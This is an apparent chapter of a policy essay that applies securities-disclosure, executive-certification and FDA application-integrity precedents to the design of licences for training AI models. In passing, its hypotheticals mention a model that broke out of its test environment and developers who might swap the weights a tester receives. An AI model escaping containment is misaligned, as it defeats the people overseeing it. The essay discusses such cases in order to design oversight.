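The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company that had allegedly not disclosed a threat to its business. A Macquarie subsidiary ran terminals that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016, the International Maritime Organization adopted a rule limiting sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent.

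SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue. Moab, an investor, argued that breaking this duty was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the part of the rule that Moab relied on bans only omissions that leave "statements made" misleading. An investor must therefore identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing, and a half-truth to a child who admits only to having had dessert.

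The decision did not make silence safe. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules, and investors can still sue over half-truths. In August 2024, the appeals court again allowed Moab's suit to proceed, finding that the Supreme Court's decision had little effect on its earlier ruling, as Law360 reported on its page for *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al.*

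Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers the omission of a material fact "required to be stated" in the registration statement. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this wording to show that Congress knew how to penalise a pure omission. In the earlier example, an applicant did not volunteer that one of its models had broken out of a test environment. A rule like the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 would not cover that omission, and a rule like section 11 would cover it only if the form asked about past incidents.

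Section 11 tests each part of the registration statement as of the date it became effective. A licensing law could similarly require the application to be accurate on the day the authority grants the licence. In the earlier example, a compute figure was right in March but wrong after the company doubled the run in May. The figure would count as false if the authority granted the licence in June. If the authority granted it in April, only a duty to update would cover the change.

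### Strict liability and the 1995 safe harbour

Under Section 11, good faith is no defence for a company whose registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, though the company can contest the damages. Buyers can also sue the directors, the underwriters who sell the shares and the officers who sign the statement, but these defendants can plead due diligence. To succeed, a director must generally show that she investigated reasonably and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statement was accurate and complete. For passages prepared by an outside expert, such as audited accounts, she need only show that she neither believed they were untrue nor had reasonable grounds to believe so.

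Courts have applied the defence strictly. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968), a federal court in New York refused it to an outside director who had joined the board only weeks before the offering and had relied on colleagues' assurances without checking them. The court allowed him the defence only for the audited figures. A comparable rule for licence applications would give directors a reason to ask for the actual test results.

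Congress took a more lenient approach to forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Companies had complained that investors sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price dropped. The act created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a company is protected from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Apart from immaterial forecasts, it protects a company in two situations:

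- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the outcome differ.
- The investor cannot prove actual knowledge that the forecast was false or misleading. If a company made the forecast, the person with this knowledge must be an executive officer who made or approved it. Recklessness is not enough.

The statute joins these conditions with "or", so several federal appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect even a forecast that the company knew was false. However, courts do not treat a warning that something might happen as meaningful if the company knows it has already happened. The safe harbour also does not stop the SEC from suing.

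The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, so it would not protect the forecast about future models in Anthropic's prospectus. The usual justification is that investors have no earlier forecasts from the company by which to judge the new one. A regulator would have the same problem with a first-time licence applicant, which is one reason not to give such applicants this protection. The cautionary-language condition would be especially unsuitable, because an applicant could protect a false forecast by adding well-drafted warnings.

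### Applying the tests to one sentence

Suppose an applicant writes, "We expect no material gain in biological capability." Both the developer and the authority rely on this forecast to determine which safeguards the model needs. After training, the model is much better than its predecessor at helping novices with dangerous laboratory work. No court has applied securities law tests to such a statement, so the results here are inferences from the cases and assume that a licensing law has adopted equivalent rules.

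The company tested smaller models and asked seven specialists to review the results. Six expected no significant gain. The most junior predicted a large one, and the application did not mention it. This closely resembles the example of the six senior lawyers and their junior colleague. The company's forecast was wrong, but it was sincere and had a reasonable basis. The result might change if the dissenter were the only virologist on the panel, because a reader would then expect that view to carry more weight.

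**No inquiry.** The chief executive sincerely believed the sentence, but nobody had run a biology test or consulted a biologist. Although the statement of belief is true, a reader would assume the company had looked into the matter, so failing to disclose that it had not probably makes the sentence misleading under *Omnicare*. A director who asked no questions could not plead due diligence.

**A contrary memo.** Three weeks before filing, an internal memo predicted that the model's score on a virology test would rise from 30 to 55 percent. The executive who approved the sentence had read the memo and agreed with it, so the sentence misstates what the company believed. The company might answer that it did not consider a 25-point rise "material", but that would be hard to maintain if its own policy required stronger security at a score of 50 percent.

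| Internal evidence | Rule modelled on section 11 | Rule modelled on Rule 10b-5 | Rule modelled on the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided panel | Not liable | Not liable | Protected |
| No inquiry | Probably liable | Liable only if at least reckless | Protected, since no executive knew the forecast was false |
| Contrary memo | Liable | Liable | Not protected, unless adequate warnings are enough on their own |

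The rules differ most when the company has made no inquiry. Under the safe harbour, a company is better off not testing for a capability it would rather not find, whereas section 11 makes that choice risky. A licensing body that depends on applicants to look for dangers therefore has a strong reason to prefer the section 11 approach.

### Boilerplate, silence and better questions

Critics of strict liability say it encourages companies to write boilerplate that would fit any company, or to say nothing. Omnicare argued similarly that unpredictable liability would lead companies to withhold their opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that section 11 already applied to factual statements and that it had seen no sign of this effect there. It said a company could protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it was. The Court also noted that companies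 have a reason to speak because they want to sell their securities.

That last point does not apply to licensing. A company selling shares benefits from telling investors about its strengths, but an applicant may gain nothing from telling an authority that its model could be dangerous. If it can choose what to disclose, it has a strong reason to write as little as possible about biology.

Research on annual reports gives the critics some support. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that American companies' reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Three topics, including risk disclosures, accounted for nearly all the added length. New disclosure requirements explained most of the growth, so requiring companies to say more would not solve the problem by itself.

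Other studies found useful information in these disclosures. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that the market reacted more strongly to filings whose risk factors were more specific. None of these studies isolates the effect of strict liability, but together they suggest that the wording of a disclosure matters more than its length.

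A licensing body could get specific wording by asking specific questions. An open request to describe biological risks invites a paragraph saying that capabilities may differ from expectations. The form could instead ask for:

- the expected score on a named test, and the chance that it will exceed the level that requires stronger safeguards;
- every internal forecast of biological capability from the past six months, including those that disagree;
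- the tests and specialists behind the answer, or a statement that there were none.

Requiring a single probability prevents an applicant from giving a range too wide to be useful. If it adjusted the figure in its own favour, a comparison with its internal forecasts would show the discrepancy. If it withheld one of those forecasts, the authority could act on the omission without proving what anyone at the company believed.

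## Executives who sign: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the UK Senior Managers Regime

A fine on a company for a false application may not affect the manager who prepared it. Certification requires a named person to sign a statement that a filing is accurate and complete, so that person can face personal consequences if it is not.

Suppose a manager will earn a $2 million bonus if the licence arrives on time, and the authority has a 20 percent chance of detecting and proving a lie. A personal fine of $1 million has an expected cost of only $200,000. A ban from the industry that would cost her $15 million in future earnings has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the bonus.

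Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the heads of US public companies to sign statements certifying their companies' financial reports. Under the UK Senior Managers Regime, financial regulators instead record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of a firm, and they can punish that manager for misleading them even if the manager signed nothing.

### What American executives certify

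Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Two of its sections require a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Section 302 is the more detailed. Under the rules in the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer certifies that:

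- she has reviewed the report;
- to her knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or half-truth, and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition;
- she and the other signers are responsible for procedures that bring important information to them, and have recently evaluated those procedures;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

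Signers may not change the certificate's wording. The statement about procedures matters most in a large company. An executive who had arranged to hear no bad news could truthfully certify that she knew of no falsehood, but she would be lying if she certified that she had designed procedures to keep her informed.

The phrase "fairly presents" also requires more than compliance with accounting rules. The SEC wanted signers to vouch that the financial disclosures as a whole were accurate and complete. Under a similar standard, an AI developer that reported only its 12 weakest benchmark results out of 212 would have filed a false certificate, even if those 12 results were accurate.

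Section 906 adds a shorter certificate, backed by criminal penalties, in which the officers state that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1350, an officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer also certifies it "willfully", the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

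The section does not define "willfully", but the greater offence must require more than knowing that the report is deficient, because the lesser offence already requires that. In *Ratzlaf*, the Supreme Court took the word to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, an executive who knows that the revenue figure is false commits the greater offence only if she also knows that signing is illegal. If she thinks of her signature as a formality, she commits the lesser offence, though few executives could plausibly claim not to know that signing was illegal. Neither offence covers an executive who signed recklessly or negligently, although the SEC can bring a civil case over a careless section 302 certificate.

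The penalties were less new than they looked. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004), anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report could already get ten years in prison before the act. The certificate mainly made it harder for the two top officers to claim that they had never read the report. According to an article in the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002), section 906 appeared to set no criminal penalty for failing to certify at all. This gap is sensible, because an officer with doubts should be able to refuse to sign. A licensing body could reject an unsigned application.

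### Chains of sub-certification

The SEC estimated that certifying a foreign company's annual report would take about five extra hours, but companies did far more than that. Chief executives who could not check every figure asked the managers below them to sign too, and those managers asked their own staff. This practice, called sub-certification, spread within a year. In a survey of 555 finance officials, reported in IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003), more than two-thirds had to certify the information they provided.

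Sub-certification is now routine. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 102 public companies for *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance*. *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (Ervine, 2026) reports that 92 percent of the companies collect sub-certificates every quarter and 84 percent collect them from more than 11 employees.

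A chain of signatures like this could help a licensing body. If the head of a data centre has signed for the number of chips and the head of biology testing has signed for the list of tests, an investigator knows whom to ask. The engineer who knows about the second training site also has to disclose it or sign a false statement.

The survey points to several ways the chain can fail. Only 38 percent of companies give a formal summary of the answers to the committee that decides what to disclose, so a warning may never reach anyone who can act on it. Sixty-eight percent use the same form for everybody, although a treasurer and a factory manager know different things. And 78 percent send out the forms after the reporting period has ended, which is reasonable for accounts, but a warning about a training run is of little use once the run is over.

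Sub-certificates can also protect senior executives, because a chief executive who holds 20 signed assurances has good evidence that she believed the report. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warned companies that responsibility might end up with someone else, or that nobody would know who held it. Ten years after the act, Insurance Journal (2012) reported that companies' efforts to insulate their executives were one reason for the small number of criminal cases.

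### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. The indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleged that he and his senior officers had added about $2.7 billion of fictitious income to the company's accounts since 1996. Staff described the false entries as "filling the gap" between the real results and what Wall Street expected.

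Three charges concerned certificates. The first was for one that Scrushy signed himself on 14 August 2002, two weeks after the act became law. The second was for causing the finance chief and the chief executive who briefly held the post in November 2002 to certify a false report that month. The third was for trying to get the finance chief to certify another in March 2003. Prosecutors could therefore pursue a person who caused someone else to sign a false certificate, as well as the person who signed it.

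According to the indictment, when the act took effect in August 2002, some accounting staff said they would make no more false entries, and a senior officer balked at signing the quarterly report. According to prosecutors, Scrushy agreed to stop inflating income, though more than $1 billion of fictitious assets would stay on the books. He allegedly won the officer over with a promise to "not play games anymore" and the post of finance chief at a part of the business they considered clean. By the following March, a senior officer was cooperating with the government.

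Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy, as PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges* reported. Scrushy did not testify. His lawyers argued that the other executives had committed the fraud without his knowledge. On 28 June 2005, after a trial of about five months, the jury acquitted him on all 36 charges.

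A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, so any explanation is partly guesswork. In interviews that Fox News reported, jurors accepted that there had been a fraud but said they had seen no "smoking gun" that tied Scrushy to it. The witnesses who said he knew about the fraud had admitted to crimes. Some lawyers thought the location mattered more and believed a jury in a neutral city would have convicted him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005). WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also claimed ignorance, but a New York jury convicted him in March 2005.

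Prosecutors charged Scrushy with the "willfully" version of the certification offence, but the "knowing" version would probably not have helped them, because a jury that doubted whether he knew about the fraud would have had to acquit him under either. The lead prosecutor told CNN/Money (2005) that the verdict did not reveal anything about the certification rule itself.

A civil court, which requires less proof than a criminal one, found him liable for $2.88 billion. JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009) reports that he had also settled with the SEC for $81 million. A licensing body that can ban or fine a signer under a civil standard of proof would not have to convince a criminal jury.

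### How often prosecutors and the SEC use the certificates

Criminal cases remained rare after Scrushy's acquittal. Insurance Journal reported that only a handful of people had faced criminal charges over false certificates by the act's tenth anniversary. But the SEC had by then cited the act's certification rules in more than 200 civil cases.

Brian Block, the former finance chief of a property company, is one of the few executives convicted by a jury of false certification. *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners Sentenced*, a press release from the US Attorney's office in Manhattan, describes how a colleague told Block in 2014 that the company had overstated a key measure of its first-quarter performance, publishing $0.26 a share instead of $0.23. Correct second-quarter figures would have exposed the error, so Block and two colleagues met in his office the day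 before filing and typed invented numbers into his spreadsheet. He then certified the second-quarter report. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison and fined $100,000.

A signed certificate does not prove that the executive knew the filing was false, so prosecutors need other evidence of that. They could show that Block was in the room with the spreadsheet, but at HealthSouth they relied much more on what former colleagues said Scrushy knew.

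The SEC could use section 302 against careless executives without proving they knew a certification was false, but it rarely does. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, counts fewer than two dozen actions under the certification rule from 2020 to 2024 against chief executives and finance chiefs, most of whom ran small companies. By comparison, the SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. It has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false one.

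Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice. The law was also unclear for some years. In the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo, head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, a judge decided that a false certificate was not an independent violation, according to the order reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011). A federal appeals court took the opposite view in 2016. A licensing law should state that a false certificate is an offence in itself, so that the authority does not have to prove a wider fraud.

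### The British approach

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. "Certification" here instead means that firms certify each year that certain staff below the top level are fit for their jobs.

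Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. The firm's application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager will be in charge of, and the firm must update it when the job changes significantly. If something goes wrong, the regulator can use the statement to see who was in charge. An AI developer might have to name, before anyone had a reason to conceal anything, one person responsible for compute figures, another for capability tests and another for security.

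A senior manager also has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area. The regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that she did not do what someone in her position could reasonably be expected to do. Suppose a developer declares an outdated compute figure. The executive responsible for compute could be liable even if she did not know the figure was wrong. Her position would be strong if she had set up a monthly comparison with the chip bookings, and weak if she had ignored two emails about a discrepancy.

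A 2013 act would have put the burden of proof on managers. If a bank broke a rule, the responsible manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could show that she had taken reasonable steps. Supporters thought this fair because the manager knows best what she did and has the records. Opponents objected to presuming guilt in a case that could end a career. The Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop the idea, and the regime began in March 2016 with the burden on the regulator.

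A licensing body could keep the burden of proof on itself and still get much of the benefit of shifting it to executives. It could require each responsible executive to record whom she asked and what they answered, and treat a missing record as evidence that she did not ask.

### Jes Staley's letter

In 2019, the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. Barclays replied on 8 October in a letter that Staley had approved. According to *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority*, an early procedural ruling by the Upper Tribunal, the two statements at issue were that the relationship was not close and that the two men's last contact was well before Staley joined Barclays in December 2015.

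Emails contradicted both claims. Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). Money Age's *FCA ban on former Barclays CEO upheld by Tribunal* reported that he had also been in touch with Epstein in the days before his appointment. The FCA decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. Staley challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, a court that reviews such decisions, arguing that the letter was accurate.

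Staley lost on 26 June 2025. Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) summarises the findings. Staley knew the letter's contents were inaccurate when he approved it, and he recklessly misled the FCA by letting Barclays make those statements. He broke the rules that require people in his position to act with integrity, be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose information the FCA would reasonably expect to be told.

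The tribunal cut the fine to £1.1 million because it recalculated the penalty without shares that Staley had not yet fully earned (LexisNexis, 2025). He did not seek permission to appeal in time, and the FCA issued its final notice on 23 July.

Barclays sent the letter, but Staley was responsible because he had approved it and had not corrected it. His liability did not depend on a certificate. This matters for licence applications, because lawyers may draft every answer and the chief executive may only approve them by email.

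The disclosure rule also covers omissions, which a certificate might not cover. Even if a licence form did not ask about past incidents, a senior manager with a personal duty to tell the authority what it would reasonably expect to know might have to report that a model had escaped its test environment.

The case took five years and nine months from the letter to the final notice. An AI developer could train and replace several generations of models in that time. A licensing body would need a faster interim measure, such as refusing to accept an executive's approval on any application while it investigates them.

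### Cutting back the British regime

The government and both regulators are now simplifying the regime. *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* reports that the regime has a reputation for raising standards of governance and conduct, but that the industry has long complained about cost and delay. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, the official aim is to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individuals accountable.

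The FCA and PRA published their first set of final rules to reform the regime on 22 April 2026. The changes listed in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) include those to criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities, and the rule on covering a senior post for up to 12 weeks. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026) reported that most changes took effect two days later and that the FCA expected to consult on a second set before the end of the year.

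Larger changes need an act of Parliament, and the King's Speech of May 2026 included a financial services bill to make them. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, the planned legislation would remove the yearly certification of less senior staff from statute and let the regulators design a more proportionate replacement. The complaints are mainly about checking and rechecking large numbers of people. A regime for a few dozen AI developers, with perhaps five responsible executives each, would involve far less of that work.

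### Whether signing changes conduct

The first American certificates provided a natural experiment. On 27 June 2002, a month before Congress passed the act, the SEC ordered the heads of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem's *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found no unusual share-price reaction around the deadline, whether or not companies certified. Haslem said in a Florida State University (2007) announcement that this was because the market had already worked out which companies were good or bad.

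*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and found the opposite, that companies whose executives certified had unusually high share returns on average. The disagreement is hard to resolve, and share prices are an indirect measure anyway. They show whether investors learned something from the certificates, but an executive might check her accounts much more carefully before signing without the price moving.

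*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that had included a certificate voluntarily, before the law required it, were less likely to use accounting choices to push up their earnings. But this may be because honest companies were more willing to certify. If so, the certificates identified honest companies without making any company more honest, and compulsory certificates would not even identify them, because every company has to sign.

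Psychologists have tested signatures more directly, with an embarrassing result. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people cheated less on a form if they signed a promise of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In the original experiment, signing first made people 53 percent less likely to cheat, according to Scientific American's *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*. Several government agencies changed their forms.

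The five researchers who reported this finding later tested it again with two others. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that it failed in five related experiments with 4,559 participants and in a large direct repeat of one of the original experiments. In 2021, other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data in the original paper's field experiment on car insurance customers. The journal retracted the paper that September (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*).

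Those experiments compared two places for a signature, so they don't show whether signing is better than not signing. *Collective Honesty?* tested that. Among people working alone, 2 of 20 who signed overstated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who didn't. The groups were so small that one more overstatement among the signers would have made the difference statistically insignificant. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which used seven larger studies, found that written honesty oaths might help, but only slightly.

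A licensing body should therefore expect signing itself to have little effect. Participants in these experiments played for small sums and faced no risk of prosecution. If certificates deter executives, it is probably because signers expect someone to check, and the SEC's record gives the heads of large companies little reason to expect that.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and technical claims

Certification may put the wrong person at risk. A company could appoint a well-paid "head of regulatory declarations" with no authority and let that person take the blame. At HealthSouth, subordinates pleaded guilty while the founder, Richard Scrushy, was acquitted. A licensing law can reduce this danger by naming the posts that must sign, always including the chief executive, and by punishing anyone who causes another person to sign a false certificate, as prosecutors tried to do with Scrushy.

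The case of the officer who balked at signing HealthSouth's report suggests a further rule. If a designated signer refuses to sign, or changes jobs in the three months before filing, the company should have to tell the authority and explain why. Otherwise the company can keep replacing signers until someone agrees.

Defensive paperwork is harder to fix. Executives with their careers at stake will collect assurances from everyone below them, and staff may sign a long questionnaire without reading it. The paperwork could also discourage people from speaking up, because an employee who knows that her manager has signed a false assurance may feel that the falsehood is now his responsibility. Shorter and more specific forms would help, as would sending every sub-certificate to the authority with the application. An executive could then no longer keep them private as a defence while ignoring the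 warnings in them.

Many chief executives also can't judge technical claims, such as whether a model's score on a virology test will rise from 30 percent to 55. The head of a hospital chain can't recalculate its accounts either, but the law still expects her to have procedures that bring problems to her attention. A chief executive can truthfully certify that she asked the people who would know, and that the application includes what they told her. Someone who understands the technical claims needs to sign for those.

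Personal liability might drive good people out of these jobs or lead them to demand more pay. Very strict liability would probably do so, since nobody can guarantee a forecast. The risk is much smaller if a signer is liable only for what she knew, ignored or failed to ask about. Other industries also expose individuals. Drug company executives have signed plans to correct false data, and courts have jailed people over rigged diesel cars.

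### A certificate for a training run

No licensing body has yet written such a certificate, so this outline is an inference from the two regimes. The certificate should cover what the signers can know on the day they sign.

| What the certificate states | Who signs | Evidence that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The application lists every site and chip that the run will use, and gives total compute including earlier runs on the same weights | Head of computing | A booking at an unlisted site |
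| The test register includes every capability test of the developer's current models, including abandoned ones | Head of testing | Logs of a test missing from the register |
| The forecasts are those the company uses for its own decisions, and all other forecasts from the past six months are attached | Head of research | A different forecast in a memo justifying a chip order |
| The listed security measures are working today | Head of security | An inspection or an internal fault report |
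| The signers above had full access to records, and any disagreement they raised is attached | Chief executive | A message telling a signer to leave something out |

Nobody should have to certify that the model will be safe or that its capabilities will stay within the forecast. A cautious executive could not honestly sign that, so the requirement would favour reckless ones. The certificate should not qualify facts within the signer's own department, such as the number of chips, with "to my knowledge". That qualifier is fair for other facts if the signer also certifies what she did to find them out.

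Penalties could increase with the signer's degree of fault. A signer who carelessly gave a wrong chip count might pay a fine, and one who signed without asking anybody might face a ban. Only a signer who knew the statement was false would risk prison. The company should not be allowed to reimburse the signer for a fine.

The executives should sign again on the day the authority grants the licence, and each should be personally responsible for correcting her statement if it stops being true.

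## The generic drug scandal and the FDA's Application Integrity Policy

An authority that catches an applicant in one false statement must decide how far to trust the applicant's other filings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, faced this problem after 1988, when investigators discovered that makers of generic drugs had falsified test data and given money to FDA staff. Under the policy it adopted in response, now called the Application Integrity Policy, the FDA stops scientific review of a company's applications, including some that nobody has shown to be false, until the company establishes that its data are reliable. An AI licensing body could do the same, and a developer racing its competitors might fear the delay more than a fine.

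### What a generic drug application had to show

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, usually sold after the patent expires. Since 1984, US law has let the maker of a copy file an abbreviated application that relies on the original company's clinical trials. The applicant had to show that its copy contained the same active ingredient, that it could manufacture the drug properly and that the drug would keep until its expiry date. It also had to show that the copy was bioequivalent, meaning that it delivered about the same amount of the ingredient into the blood at about the same speed. A laboratory tested this by giving both products to volunteers and measuring the drug in their blood.

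The samples for that test came from a single batch, called the biobatch, which the applicant made and documented itself. An applicant whose copy might fail could therefore fill its own capsules with the brand-name drug. The laboratory would unknowingly compare the brand-name drug with itself, and the sample would almost certainly pass.

The first company to win approval for a generic drug had no generic competition until the next one arrived. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, told a House hearing in May 1989 that it had expected the first approval for generic ibuprofen but reached the market sixth. It put the lost sales at $10 million, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported. Bolar, another manufacturer, won approval for its copy of the blood pressure drug Dyazide by switching samples. It sold $140 million of the copy in two and a half years, according to Pink Sheet.

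### Detectives, gratuities and switched capsules

Mylan suspected that the FDA's generic drugs division was delaying its applications on purpose. By its chairman's account, the chemistry review of its clonidine application was nearly finished when the division gave the file to a second reviewer, who started again. She recommended approval, but her supervisor, Charles Chang, let the file sit for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started again. Mylan had applied in November 1984 and got approval in June 1987, about a year and a half after its rival Par Pharmaceutical.

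In March 1987, a former FDA chemist told Mylan that other companies were paying for faster reviews. Mylan hired private detectives, who obtained photographs and documents suggesting that Chang was taking valuable gifts from generic drug companies. In June 1988, Mylan took this evidence to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, which opened its inquiry the following month.

Some of the payments were small. Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney* describes charges that a Par executive gave Chang $500 on 15 September 1987 and that an executive of Par's subsidiary Quad gave him $1,000 the same day. Both companies pleaded guilty in July 1989. A reviewer's favour can be worth far more to an applicant than the bribe, and a licensing body with a few reviewers and a few very rich applicants would be an obvious target for bribery.

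The corruption inquiry then led investigators to false data. Vitarine, a New Jersey company, admitted substituting Dyazide for its own version in the approval process, as the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* noted. Bolar had done the same. PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory, tested Bolar's disguised capsules in late 1986, and the FDA approved the product in August 1987. According to Citeline's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty*, Mark Perkal of PharmaKinetics decided to check the Bolar samples in June 1989, when he heard about Vitarine.

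Perkal did not report Bolar. Two days before FDA investigators arrived, he let its executives replace the samples the laboratory had kept. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to four months of home detention.

PharmaKinetics had also caught Bolar attempting a substitution in 1982. The laboratory's president gave Bolar another chance, Bolar supplied tablets that looked legitimate, and the FDA approved the drug. Investigators found the laboratory's letter to Bolar only years later. A laboratory that depends on applicants for its income has a reason to forgive them. An AI licensing law could require outside evaluators to tell the authority directly if they suspect that the model they are testing is not the one in the application. The authority should itself record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, so that nobody can swap the evidence before an inspection.

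In 1991, Bolar pleaded guilty to 21 violations, paid $10 million in fines and agreed to withdraw nearly all its generic drugs, according to the Department of Justice. The fines came to about 7 percent of its sales of generic Dyazide. Losing the other products probably hurt the company much more than the fines did.

The best-known case at Par concerned its copy of Maxzide, which has the same active ingredients as Dyazide. On 6 July 1989, an FDA investigator asked for a sample from the batch that Par had used in its bioequivalence test. R. K. Patel, one of Par's founders, supplied one from current production instead. A colleague saw him do it, but Par did not tell the FDA until 21 July. Dingell suspected that the original sample contained the brand-name drug. Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch* reports that the FDA suggested a different motive,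 that the sample may have lacked an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. Patel clearly deceived the investigator, but the case does not establish that Par substituted the brand-name drug, as Bolar and Vitarine did.

Investigators caught other companies by comparing one set of records with another. Par's records for a muscle relaxant described a test batch of 50,000 tablets, but the company had used only enough raw material for 25,000. Halsey Drug had supposedly made a batch before its ingredients arrived, according to a December 1990 report in Pink Sheet. An AI inspector could similarly compare declared training compute with chip bookings.

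The counts grew as the investigation went on:

- September 1989: the FDA had found only 2 of 12 targeted companies free of problems, the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* reported. The FDA had chosen these companies because it expected violations, so they were not typical of the industry's 350 or so.
- December 1990: a subcommittee memo implicated more than a dozen companies and scores of individuals.
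- July 1991: the FDA counted four employees who had accepted illegal gratuities and eleven companies that had falsified data in applications.
- Spring 1992: when Congress passed a law in response, prosecutors had obtained 26 guilty pleas and convictions.

### How the 1991 policy works

The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) took effect on 10 September 1991. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a manual for its staff, describes the procedure in more detail.

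To invoke the policy, the FDA needs evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. A single act can be a "practice", although a "pattern" requires more than one. Wrongful acts include bribery and untrue statements of material fact, which the manual defines to include omissions. A run of careless errors can also count. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive, because a reviewer cannot rely on careless data any more than on fraudulent data.

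If the doubts concern only one application, FDA staff normally resolve them through ordinary review. They invoke the policy only when that review is inadequate, for example because the company's staff are untrustworthy or the company has no working system for checking its submissions.

**Deferral.** The FDA writes to the company and lists the affected applications. It then stops substantive scientific review of them and of new applications that raise the same doubts. Reviewers may continue to a logical stopping point, but they may not tell the company about any deficiencies they have found. The company must say what it intends to do with each application within ten days.

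**Investigation and internal review.** FDA inspectors determine how far the wrongdoing extends. The company must cooperate and take authority over FDA matters away from anyone who may have been involved, though it does not have to dismiss them. It must also search its own applications for wrongful acts, with help from a qualified outside consultant. The consultant's reports go to the FDA and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit them first.

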